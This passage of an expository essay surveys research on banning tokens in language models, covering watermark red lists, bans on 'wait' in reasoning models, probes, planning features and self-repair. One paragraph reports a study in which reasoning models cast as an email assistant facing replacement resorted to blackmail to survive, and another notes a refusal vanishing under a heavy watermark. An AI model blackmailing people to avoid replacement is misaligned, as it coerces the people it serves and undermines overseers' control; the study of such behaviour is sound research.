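"Barack" has essentially one good continuation, "Obama". If "Obama" is on the red list that follows "Barack", the model can't write the name in the usual way. The list depends only on the previous token, so under a given key this happens every time "Barack" appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore also proposed a soft version, which adds a bonus to the logits of green tokens and leaves red ones available. With a bonus of 2, a red token that had a probability of 99% still has at least 93%.

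Their sample outputs, from the small model OPT-1.3B, use this soft version. Where the text had few alternatives, the watermark sometimes changed nothing. The model continued one sports interview identically with and without the watermark, apparently from memory. In an ice hockey report, the format stayed the same but the facts changed. A goalkeeper who had stopped 28 of 30 shots in a loss to the Islanders now stopped 30 of 34 in a win over the Canadiens.

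Where there were many alternatives, the text remained fluent but could turn to a different subject. Given an opening about an online documentary called *The Opera House Project*, the model without a watermark wrote that the documentary explored the history of the Opera House. With the watermark, the model wrote that it explored Australia's National Art Gallery. Each output was a separate random draw, so the watermark may not have caused these differences. Still, the examples show that text written under a restriction can be fluent without conveying what the model would otherwise have written.

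### How much quality the red list costs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured quality mainly by perplexity, which is low when another language model finds the text predictable. *MarkTune* (2025) cites evidence that such measures do not reliably predict how much a watermark harms performance on tasks. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured task performance directly. The table shows the loss in score for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model under two versions of the hard red list.

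| Task | A quarter of the vocabulary barred | Three quarters barred |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 23.3% | 71.9% |
| Long answers to questions | 8.9% | 43.4% |
| Summaries | 14.4% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning and code completion | 44.1% | 56.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | 68.4% | 98.0% |

Short answers lost more than long ones, as we would expect if the number of alternatives matters, since a reference answer of two or three words leaves little room for rephrasing. *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025) also found that watermarks did less harm as answers got longer. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Tu and colleagues used different measures of word overlap for short and long answers.

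The last row fits the pattern less well, because open-ended instructions leave the most freedom but showed the greatest loss. GPT-4 chose between Llama 2's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. It preferred Llama 2's answer 54.7% of the time without a watermark and 17.3% with a quarter of the vocabulary barred. Three human judges gave broadly similar results. A judge choosing between two answers can reject one for any visible awkwardness, whereas a word-overlap score gives credit for the parts that are right. A model with many alternatives may also still combine them badly.

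In one example, a user asks for famous actors who began on Broadway. Without a watermark, the answer lists Hugh Jackman, Audra McDonald and Idina Menzel. With a watermark, it reads "There is a very successful list actors who started in Broadway". The watermarked answer stays on topic but names no actors, much as GPT-3 answered "France is a country" when it could not name Paris.

Refusals can disappear too. Llama 2 declined to give personal information about someone, but when a watermark strongly favoured a fixed tenth of the vocabulary, it said the person came from Hawaii. The forum user who banned " sorry" still got a refusal beginning "I'm afraid". These are single cases, but they suggest that a model can still refuse when one word is banned and can stop refusing when the restriction is heavy enough.

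Translation experiments show how much the quality of a text depends on where the software applies a restriction. Takezawa, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models*, left out the hard list because it rules out many common phrases and names. With a soft list strong enough to make even short texts detectable, translations from English to German fell from 36.4 to 5.2 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. Adjusting the bonus so that each text was only just detectable raised the score to 20.5. Their own method, which requires only as many green tokens as detection needs and searches for the places where they fit best, scored 32.7.

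The translation model was the same throughout, so most of the damage came from the restriction rather than an inability to translate. But the better methods also imposed a lighter restriction, so the gain doesn't come from placement alone. Light restrictions do little harm even without such a search. In a different translation test, *BiMark* (2025) found that a soft list with a bonus of 1 lowered BLEU only from 21.93 to 21.36, while a bonus of 2 lowered it to 19.63.

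### Fluent substitutes and lost claims

In the vowel experiment, the clumsier text kept the original claim and the fluent text lost it, so a clean paraphrase is not always better evidence of a preserved message than a garbled word. Without enforcement, the model began its history of artificial intelligence by calling it a field of computer science. Under the step-by-step ban on "u", it made the same claim but switched to Russian for "computer science". Approximately aligned decoding produced smooth English that began with the idea of thinking machines in ancient Greece and left out the claim about computer science.

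Going back to an earlier point in the text gives the model a chance to say something else. A step-by-step ban leaves "is a field of" on the page, so the model is likely to continue with the name of a field. If the software removes those words too, the model has less reason to name one. A good paraphrase after a long step back shows that the model had other likely ways to continue, but these may express the same message or a different one.

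Backtracking samplers could help to settle which, because they can save each rejected passage. An experimenter could compare the rejected passage with its replacement and with fresh runs of the same prompt. If the replacement shares more content with the rejected passage than the fresh runs do, something before the deleted words favoured that content. This might simply be the earlier sentences, so the fresh runs should start from the same point, with the same preceding text. But the model keeps no trace of what the software deleted, so the replacement would then differ from the fresh runs only in the lowered probability of one token. Any plan that outlasts the deletion must already be present in the model's processing of the remaining words, and comparing outputs cannot separate it from the ordinary influence of those words.

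## Experiments that ban words of self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often mark a check or a change of course with "wait" or "hmm". Experimenters can ban these words to see whether the model still checks its work. Unlike in translation, where the source text supplies the meaning that should survive the ban, a mathematics problem gives the model numbers but no reminder to go back and check a step.

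Models may be able to check their work without writing "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still hardly ever used the word. Models mostly acquire it from training text that contains written-out reasoning, and some acquire other habits instead, such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B's tendency to open sentences with "but" or "perhaps". These results show that models can reason well without "wait", but they don't show whether those models were checking their work.

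### Banning every "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, wanted to shorten reasoning that often repeats itself. From 32 runs of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, they listed 17 keywords, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify", "another", "other" and "any". Their method, NoWait, bans every token that contains one of these strings, except for some they exempted by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

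They tested it on benchmarks including two American school mathematics competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. The last two models in the table are distilled, meaning they learned to reason from text written by a stronger model.

| Model | AMC 2023: accuracy before and after | Change in length | AIME 2025: accuracy before and after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | -30% | 66.7% → 68.0% | -31% |
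| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | -28% | 59.3% → 62.7% | -23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | -13% | 66.7% → 64.4% | -14% |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 97.5% → 94.5% | -38% | 74.6% → 60.0% | -15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | 73.0% → 72.0% | -10% | 40.0% → 31.3% | -40% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, and each model attempted them five times, so QwQ-32B's gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 150. The distilled models' losses are much larger. Wang and colleagues think these models depend more on the structure of the reasoning they learned from. Outside mathematics, the ban lowered Qwen3-32B's score on graduate-level science questions from 69.2% to 63.1%.

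Models sometimes kept checking their work in words that were not banned. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B had to find x + y, given that y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². Under the ban, it reached the correct answer, 36, then wrote "Hold on, before finalizing answer, let me confirm" and put its values back into both equations. It then wrote "BUT hold on" and solved the problem again under the heading "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". Wang and colleagues present this solution as concise, with two quick checks, although it contains a complete second derivation.

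"Hold on" is a synonym that was not on the list. The capitalised words look like banned words that got through, and the solution also contains "checking" and a lower-case "but", which the rule as described should have blocked. Either the hand-edited list was incomplete or the model built the words from smaller tokens.

In another example, QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that also processes video, had to say how a pendulum's energy changes when a woman adds something to a frictionless experiment. With no ban, it wrote 2,119 tokens in which it considered whether extra mass would matter, doubted itself several times and decided that the energy stays the same. Under the ban, it wrote 445 tokens describing the video and then chose the same answer without any argument about energy. It replaced three banned words in its English description, using Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros"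 for "other". Like "ojos" for "eyes", these substitutions kept the words' meanings, but they did not preserve the reasoning that the model had done without the ban.

Wang and colleagues didn't count how often the models still checked their work under the ban. The shorter outputs suggest that many checks disappeared, and the stable scores of the larger models suggest that most of the missing checks weren't needed.

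### Banning only the hesitant "wait"

Some checks find a mistake, while others merely confirm a step that was already right. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the confirming ones. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve 500 mathematics problems and used another language model to classify its reflective steps. On a small set that they also labelled by hand, the classifier was right 80.6% of the time. "Wait" tended to have a lower probability when it opened a confirming step than when it opened another kind of reflection. They therefore banned the word only where its probability was below a threshold τ:

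p_new(wait) = 0 if p(wait) < τ, and p(wait) otherwise

The method then renormalises the remaining probabilities. With τ at 0.7, QwQ-32B's output became 9.1% shorter, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell only from 92.2% to 92.1%. With τ at 0.9, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's output became 18.7% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 64.2%. When the rule also covered "alternatively" and "but", the output became 44% shorter and accuracy fell to 62.4%.

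Liu and colleagues report that when the rule blocks a "wait" that would have begun a necessary reflection, the model can begin it with another likely token. In their example, all eight of the most probable first words led to more checking. At points where the model would only have confirmed its work, some of the eight most probable words led it to continue the solution instead.

Renormalisation explains why the same ban can have such different effects. In an invented example, a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4, other ways to begin a check 0.55 and moving on 0.05. With "Wait" banned, the model still begins a check 92% of the time. If the other ways to begin a check had only 0.1 and moving on had 0.5, that would fall to 17%. This is surface form competition again, but between ways of starting a check instead of names for an object.

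The evidence for compensation is weak, however. The rule never blocks a "wait" whose probability is above the threshold, so many necessary reflections may still have begun with "wait". Liu and colleagues also did not count the reflections that began with other words.

Liu and colleagues' main example also shows how hard it is to tell which checks are dispensable. The problem asks how many ways there are to shelve three mathematics books and five English books if each subject stays together. At one point the model wrote "Wait", went back to an earlier approach and confirmed a total of 4,320. In three of four fresh continuations from that point, it skipped the "Wait" and restated the total. That total is wrong. There are two blocks to arrange, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440. A real check would therefore have been useful, although they present this one as redundant.

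### Telling the model to stop, and stopping it

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) compared a token ban with a prompt prohibiting the same words in two distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 7B version. The list contained 31 words that often open reflective sentences, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe", "let", "I" and "we". The models could still use "but" and "check".

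The token ban blocked the last token of each listed word. The prohibition was an instruction in the prompt that named the words and required "formal, objective language only". The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Test | 1.5B: neither | 1.5B: prohibition | 1.5B: token ban | 7B: neither | 7B: prohibition | 7B: token ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
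| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, the prohibition could make "wait" more frequent than it was with no instruction. This fits Rana's finding that telling a model not to use a word sometimes makes the word more likely. The token ban removed the listed words, but much of the 7B model's output still contained reflection.

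On GSM8K, the effect on the 7B model's checking was the opposite. Under the prohibition, many responses that had contained reflection no longer did. The token ban removed the words, but almost all of these responses kept their reflection, although it could move from before the answer to after it. The prohibition could therefore remove checking on one test even though it left the words in place on another.

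The prohibition's instruction to use formal language may explain much of this contrast. Textbook solutions rarely include the author's doubts, so a model that imitates them would be less likely to stop and check its work. The token ban doesn't specify a style and has no effect until the model is about to complete a listed word. A fairer comparison would drop the formal-language instruction from the prohibition or include it in the prompt in both conditions.

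In one GSM8K solution under the token ban, the model corrected itself without using the banned tokens. It wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and rejected its first answer of 170 because it had left out the sister's apples, then gave the correct answer, 350. It attributed the wrong answer to "the assistant", perhaps because it couldn't write "I".

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the markers are unnecessary, because Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. When Liu and colleagues ran the same 7B model on the same AIME with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it averaged 13,782 tokens per response and solved 50.8% of the problems, compared with 21.6% in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Under a short limit, a ban can raise the score just by helping the model finish in time. A comparison with other bans is more informative. Both models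 did worse on all four tests when Yu and colleagues banned random words, or equally common ordinary words, than when they banned the reflection markers.

### Recognising a check without its usual words

Researchers often measure reflection by counting certain words. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), for example, counts 13 triggers, including "wait", "hold on", "verify" and "but". This method cannot show whether a model still checks its work when those words are banned, because the count would fall even if the model checked just as much.

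Yu and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether each response contained reflection during the reasoning, after the answer, both or neither. Their instructions define reflection by what the text does, such as recalculating a step, testing a claim on a concrete case or trying another method. Expressing confidence or doubt isn't enough. This is the right kind of definition because it would include the example of the sister's apples and exclude an empty "hmm".

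The examples in the instructions are less well chosen. Three of the four examples of reflection contain "Wait", and the only example without reflection doesn't. If the judge learned to rely on that word, it would have missed some of the checking under the token ban, so this flaw can't have produced the finding that checking continued. Yu and colleagues also report no comparison between the judge's decisions and human judgments, which is a more serious problem. Without one, nobody knows how often, if ever, the judge counted an ordinary calculation as a recalculation.

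Results from Kou and colleagues show that an AI judge can get even the direction of a change wrong. They had a panel of people label 60 sentences written by a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences in which the model revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge's labels matched the panel's reasonably well on individual sentences but showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the panel's result. Neither judge was the one that Yu and colleagues used.

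A test with planted errors would depend less on a judge. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, a version of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the faulty solutions and 25.4% of the correct ones. An experimenter could repeat this with the markers banned and record whether the model corrects the number. If it corrected planted mistakes about as often as it did without the ban, it would still be checking its work, and anyone could verify the corrections.

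### Removing a whole thought

A model that is banned from using a word can still express the same thought in other words. Some researchers instead remove an entire sentence of reasoning and check whether the model restates its content.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how replacing individual sentences in the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B changed its final answers to ten difficult mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning off just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and looked at the runs in which a sentence with a different meaning took its place. Replacing a plan or an expression of doubt changed the final answers more than replacing a calculation. However, if the original sentence reappeared later in a run, this method would underestimate its importance.

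Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how persistently the content of a removed sentence returned, which they call resilience. They removed a sentence and let the model continue. A program then searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match was close enough, the program cut the text off there and the model continued again. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the content fails to return.

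Macar and colleagues applied this measure to decision-making rather than mathematics. Four reasoning models played an office email assistant facing replacement, and the researchers analysed 20 pieces of reasoning from each model in which the assistant resorted to blackmail. Sentences about the assistant's own survival were the easiest to remove in all four models and typically disappeared after one to four rounds. Important planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them changed the models' decisions more.

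A planning sentence that returns after several deletions looks like a purpose that survives the loss of its wording, but probability can explain the score too. If the content has a constant chance q of returning in each round, the average number of returns before it fails is

q / (1 − q)

A score of 1 then corresponds to a 50% chance of returning, and a score of 4 to an 80% chance. In practice, the chance probably changes from round to round, because each cut leaves different text. A high score may only mean that the emails in the prompt and the earlier reasoning strongly suggest the same plan.

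The matching is also approximate because it relies on similarity between vectors, as in the *Gatsby* experiment. A long continuation is more likely to contain an accidental match. Running the same search with sentences from unrelated reasoning would show how often that happens.

### Where synonyms run out

When "wait" is banned, "hold on" is easy to explain because it is a synonym. In other cases, the model did more than substitute a synonym. It spent several sentences putting 9 and 27 back into two equations, or rereading a problem and noticing that the sister's apples were missing. The similarity between one banned token and its neighbours can't fully explain these longer activities.

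The plain explanation, that the model moves to the next most likely word, can be extended to cover checks that begin without the banned words, as it can for other repairs. Worked solutions often include a check soon after an answer, so a model trained on them may be likely to start one there, whatever the first word, and the problem is still on the page for it to work from. This account is reasonable, but it no longer concerns only the next most likely word, because it assumes the model has a tendency to check its answers, which many different openings can trigger. These outputs can't show whether an internal state represents the check before its first word appears.

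Even if there is such a state, it need not be an intention to communicate. Someone can add up a bill twice to check the total without telling anyone anything. Likewise, a model's check can work by changing what the model writes next, whether or not anyone reads the check.

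## What measurements inside the model show

Outputs alone can't establish whether a model has a content plan, meaning an internal state that represents what to say and helps cause the choice of words. But anyone with access to a model's weights can record and change the numbers it computes while producing each token.

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the newest token into logits. A token ban acts only after the model has computed these logits.

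A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. The researcher collects states from texts that do and don't involve some concept, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to one when the state h comes from a text with the concept and close to zero otherwise. If the probe also works on new texts, the states contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning.

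A probe alone can't establish that a model has a content plan, because it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. An intervention tests this. The researcher changes a hidden state, for instance by copying in the state from a different text, and lets the model continue. If the output changes to match the new state, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the state helps cause the output.

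### Concepts shared across languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced how the features affect one another, then tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

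In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the language features, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

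This is good evidence that a model can represent content apart from wording, and that the representation affects the output. It also suggests how a model could write "ojos" when a filter blocks phrases about eyes. If one feature raises the probability of the words for eyes in several languages and others favour English, the Spanish word could be the most likely one left once the filter blocks the English ones. However, nobody has traced that case.

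Features in the middle layers respond to several languages, but those in the first and last layers are mostly specific to one. English acts as a default in Haiku because the shared features have stronger direct effects on English words.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

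When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains the comparison. So the planned word had influenced the words before it as well as the end of the line. Making the same kind of change at any token other than the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

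To test whether this held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the model had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

The researchers also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. They add that the transcoder approximates the model imperfectly, and that the method doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from.

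When the "rabbit" features were injected after a first line about grey clouds and rain, the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare." Nobody had banned "rabbit", yet the model ended the line with a different word for a similar animal. If the injected features had only raised the score of the token "rabbit", "hare" would be surprising, especially since the prompt mentioned no animals. This is a single line from a handful of printed examples, but it is closer to a content plan producing a synonym than anything in the experiments with bans.

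### Do other models plan ahead?

Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a small number of persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler intervention. For a pair of rhymes such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged the hidden state near the end of the first line over 85 lines with each rhyme, and computed

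s = 1.5 × (average state for "-ain" − average state for "-ick")

Adding s to the state at a single token changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without interference.

They also checked whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. For example, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than it does other lines. It completed lines written under the intervention with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their own, so the intervention seems to have affected the earlier words too.

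Changing the state at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This complicates the result, because a change at the word "brick" is much like replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. A model could then produce the new rhyme by attending to that word later, without having selected an ending in advance. The same difficulty arises in translation, where the source text stays available throughout.

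Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two places separately in three model families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, in up to 63% of samples, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78% because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no effect and kept taking the rhyme from the last word. In those two models, the probe had found information at the line break that the models hardly used from that position.

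Ma and Rui also probed ordinary text, where their probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. Operators usually ban words in ordinary prose, so plans like those in couplets may be uncommon where bans matter. But a model could plan the content of upcoming text without planning the exact token eight places ahead, and this probe would miss that.

Very small models show weaker evidence of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported reproducing the planning site from Haiku in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, changes at the line break have no effect in these models. The intervention works only at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, where the model is choosing the next word and has no line left to plan. In one example, it raised the probability of "around"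 at that position from about 0.00000005 to 0.457.

Hanna and Ameisen count an internal state as planning only if it causes a later word and also causes earlier words that prepare for it. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models were just as likely to reach that rhyme from the original second line as from the one written after the change, so the new words had not prepared for it any better.

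This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included Qwen3, but the tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the intervention in place, which may have hidden a small contribution from the other words.

The evidence for planning in Qwen-3 is better over shorter distances. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs "an" before "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had got the article wrong. These effects became much weaker when the researchers held the other features fixed, so the "accountant" features influenced the article mainly through intermediate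 steps rather than by directly raising the score of "an".

### Knowing what the user wanted

A model can also represent an intention without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote 120 messages in which someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages come in pairs that end with the same words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse works now. They differ only at the beginning, where the sender either expresses pride or asks for blunt criticism.

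Kwon trained a probe on the hidden state just before the model's reply, using seven pairs of phrasings, and tested it on an eighth. At the best layer, it identified what the user wanted every time in all six models. A classifier using only the words did no better than chance on the new phrasings. In a harder version, the user never stated a preference but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time in this version, compared with 65% for the word-only classifier.

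The models' replies matched the user's wishes less reliably. The table gives the percentage of replies that offered no unwanted feedback when the user wanted recognition. The last column shows the results after Kwon changed the hidden state along a direction that distinguishes the two wishes.

| Model | Ordinary reply | With the hidden state changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
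| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, the information was available but often had no effect on the reply. But the intervention also reduced criticism that users had asked for. Requested criticism fell from 77% to 7% of replies in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. Kwon argues that the direction does more than turn feedback on or off, because it is nearly at right angles to one that predicts whether a reply contains feedback. In another test, on whether users wanted support or practical help, random changes worked about as well as the learned direction.

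The probe in these experiments recovers the model's representation of what the user intended, and the model could represent this without intending to communicate anything itself. For banned words, the gap between the probe's results and the model's replies matters more, because it means that finding content in the hidden state, even with perfect accuracy, doesn't show that the content will guide what the model writes.

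### Banning the word or suppressing the concept

The most informative experiment would compare banning a word with suppressing the model's internal representation of the concept. If a plan for what to say produces the workaround, the model should still express the content in other words when the word is banned, but not when the concept is suppressed, even though every word for it is still available.

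Researchers have shown the second of these effects in a few cases. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku, the model tended to write towards "habit" instead. In Qwen-3, suppressing the features for "accountant" made the model less likely to prepare for that word. Nobody had banned any words in either experiment.

The architecture guarantees part of the other effect. A silent ban doesn't change the model's calculations at the step where it first applies. Later tokens also can't change the states at earlier ones, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains for this kind of network. If software blocked "rabbit" at the end of the line, the "rabbit" features at the line break would stay as active as before. Nobody knows whether those features would go on to shape the replacement. No published study appears to have recorded or changed a model's internal states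 during a token ban.

The Taboo experiment comes closest because it includes both methods. Candussio and colleagues also had Gemma 3 4B describe words while they suppressed features for the forbidden words. For each forbidden word, they chose the feature that was most active when the model read that word in a short Italian sentence. They then pushed the hidden state away from the average of these features at every step, without telling the model which words were forbidden.

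| Method | Descriptions without forbidden words | Target among Gemma's ten likeliest guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Sampler that goes back and bans the word | 96.4% | 17.0% |
| Suppressed features | 55.7% | 21.1% |

Candussio and colleagues suggest that suppressing features preserves associations that help a guesser. But over 40% of the descriptions produced this way still contained a forbidden word or a related form. The game forbids these words because they are the best clues, so their presence may be enough to explain the higher guessing rate.

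Perhaps the forbidden words still appeared because the intervention missed the concept. A feature that responds strongly when the model reads a word may have little influence on what it writes. The researchers intervened about 85% of the way through the network, and if Gemma resembles Haiku, features that late are closer to particular words than to concepts shared across languages. More fundamentally, they suppressed the clues and not the target word, which the model had to convey. They compared only the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the clues or the target word inside the model.

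Other studies have measured internal states when the prompt forbids a word. Rana converted the hidden state after each layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through roughly the first three quarters of the network, then rose. It peaked a few layers from the end and fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. A silent ban gives the model no instruction that could cause such a fall.

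In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions such as to describe the Arctic without mentioning white bears. When they averaged the hidden state over all tokens, a probe at the first layer gave the forbidden concept an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention it. The high score is unsurprising because the averaged tokens include the words "white bear" in the instruction itself. When they used only the last token, the effect peaked at the third layer and then faded. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and can't show what the representation does while the model writes.

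### Repair without a purpose

Suppressing a concept may also fail because networks often compensate for damage. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from unrelated prompts. Attention layers move information between tokens. Across 1,209 factual prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual to the right answer, and other late layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

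They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster whose heads grow back. This ability is odd because nobody removes a network's layers in normal use. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which could teach it to work without them, but this model's training didn't include those methods.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing on a smaller scale when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families. They measured repair as

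repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the damaged model gave the correct token a higher logit than the intact model did.

Possibly 30% of the repair came from simple arithmetic. Before computing logits, a model divides the hidden state by a measure of the state's size. Disabling a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Like renormalisation after a token ban, this rescaling involves no goal.

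Layers also counteract one another in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. A layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's addition. When an experimenter removes a layer's contribution, some of the correction may disappear too, so the output may change less than expected.

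When an experimenter suppresses a concept inside a model and the content comes back, the cause may be self-repair, an ordinary feature of these networks in which other parts take over from the suppressed one. So the return isn't clear evidence that the model is persisting towards a goal. A suppression that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may have relied on the concept until other parts took over. Self-repair can't explain the first substitute after a silent ban, because the ban leaves the network intact.

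### An experiment that would combine the two

Qwen-3 14B would suit the missing experiment, because its weights and transcoders are public and Hanna and Ameisen have already found its features for planned words. The experimenter could use their prompt, "Someone who handles financial records is", and silently ban both "accountant" and "electrician". Both words take "an", so the article wouldn't favour either.

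In one condition, the experimenter would leave the hidden state unchanged. In the other, they would weaken the features for "accountant" at the word "is" and strengthen those for "electrician". If these features carry content that can guide a workaround, the model might write "an expert in wiring". That answer couldn't come from the prompt, which mentions only financial records. If the features only raise the score of one word, the ban would cancel their effect, and the model would write something like "an auditor".

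The experimenter would also have to make the same change without a ban, to confirm that it normally produces "electrician". Strengthening random features by the same amount would show how often an arbitrary disturbance leads the model to talk about wiring. The experimenter would need to test many prompts and decide in advance which paraphrases to accept.

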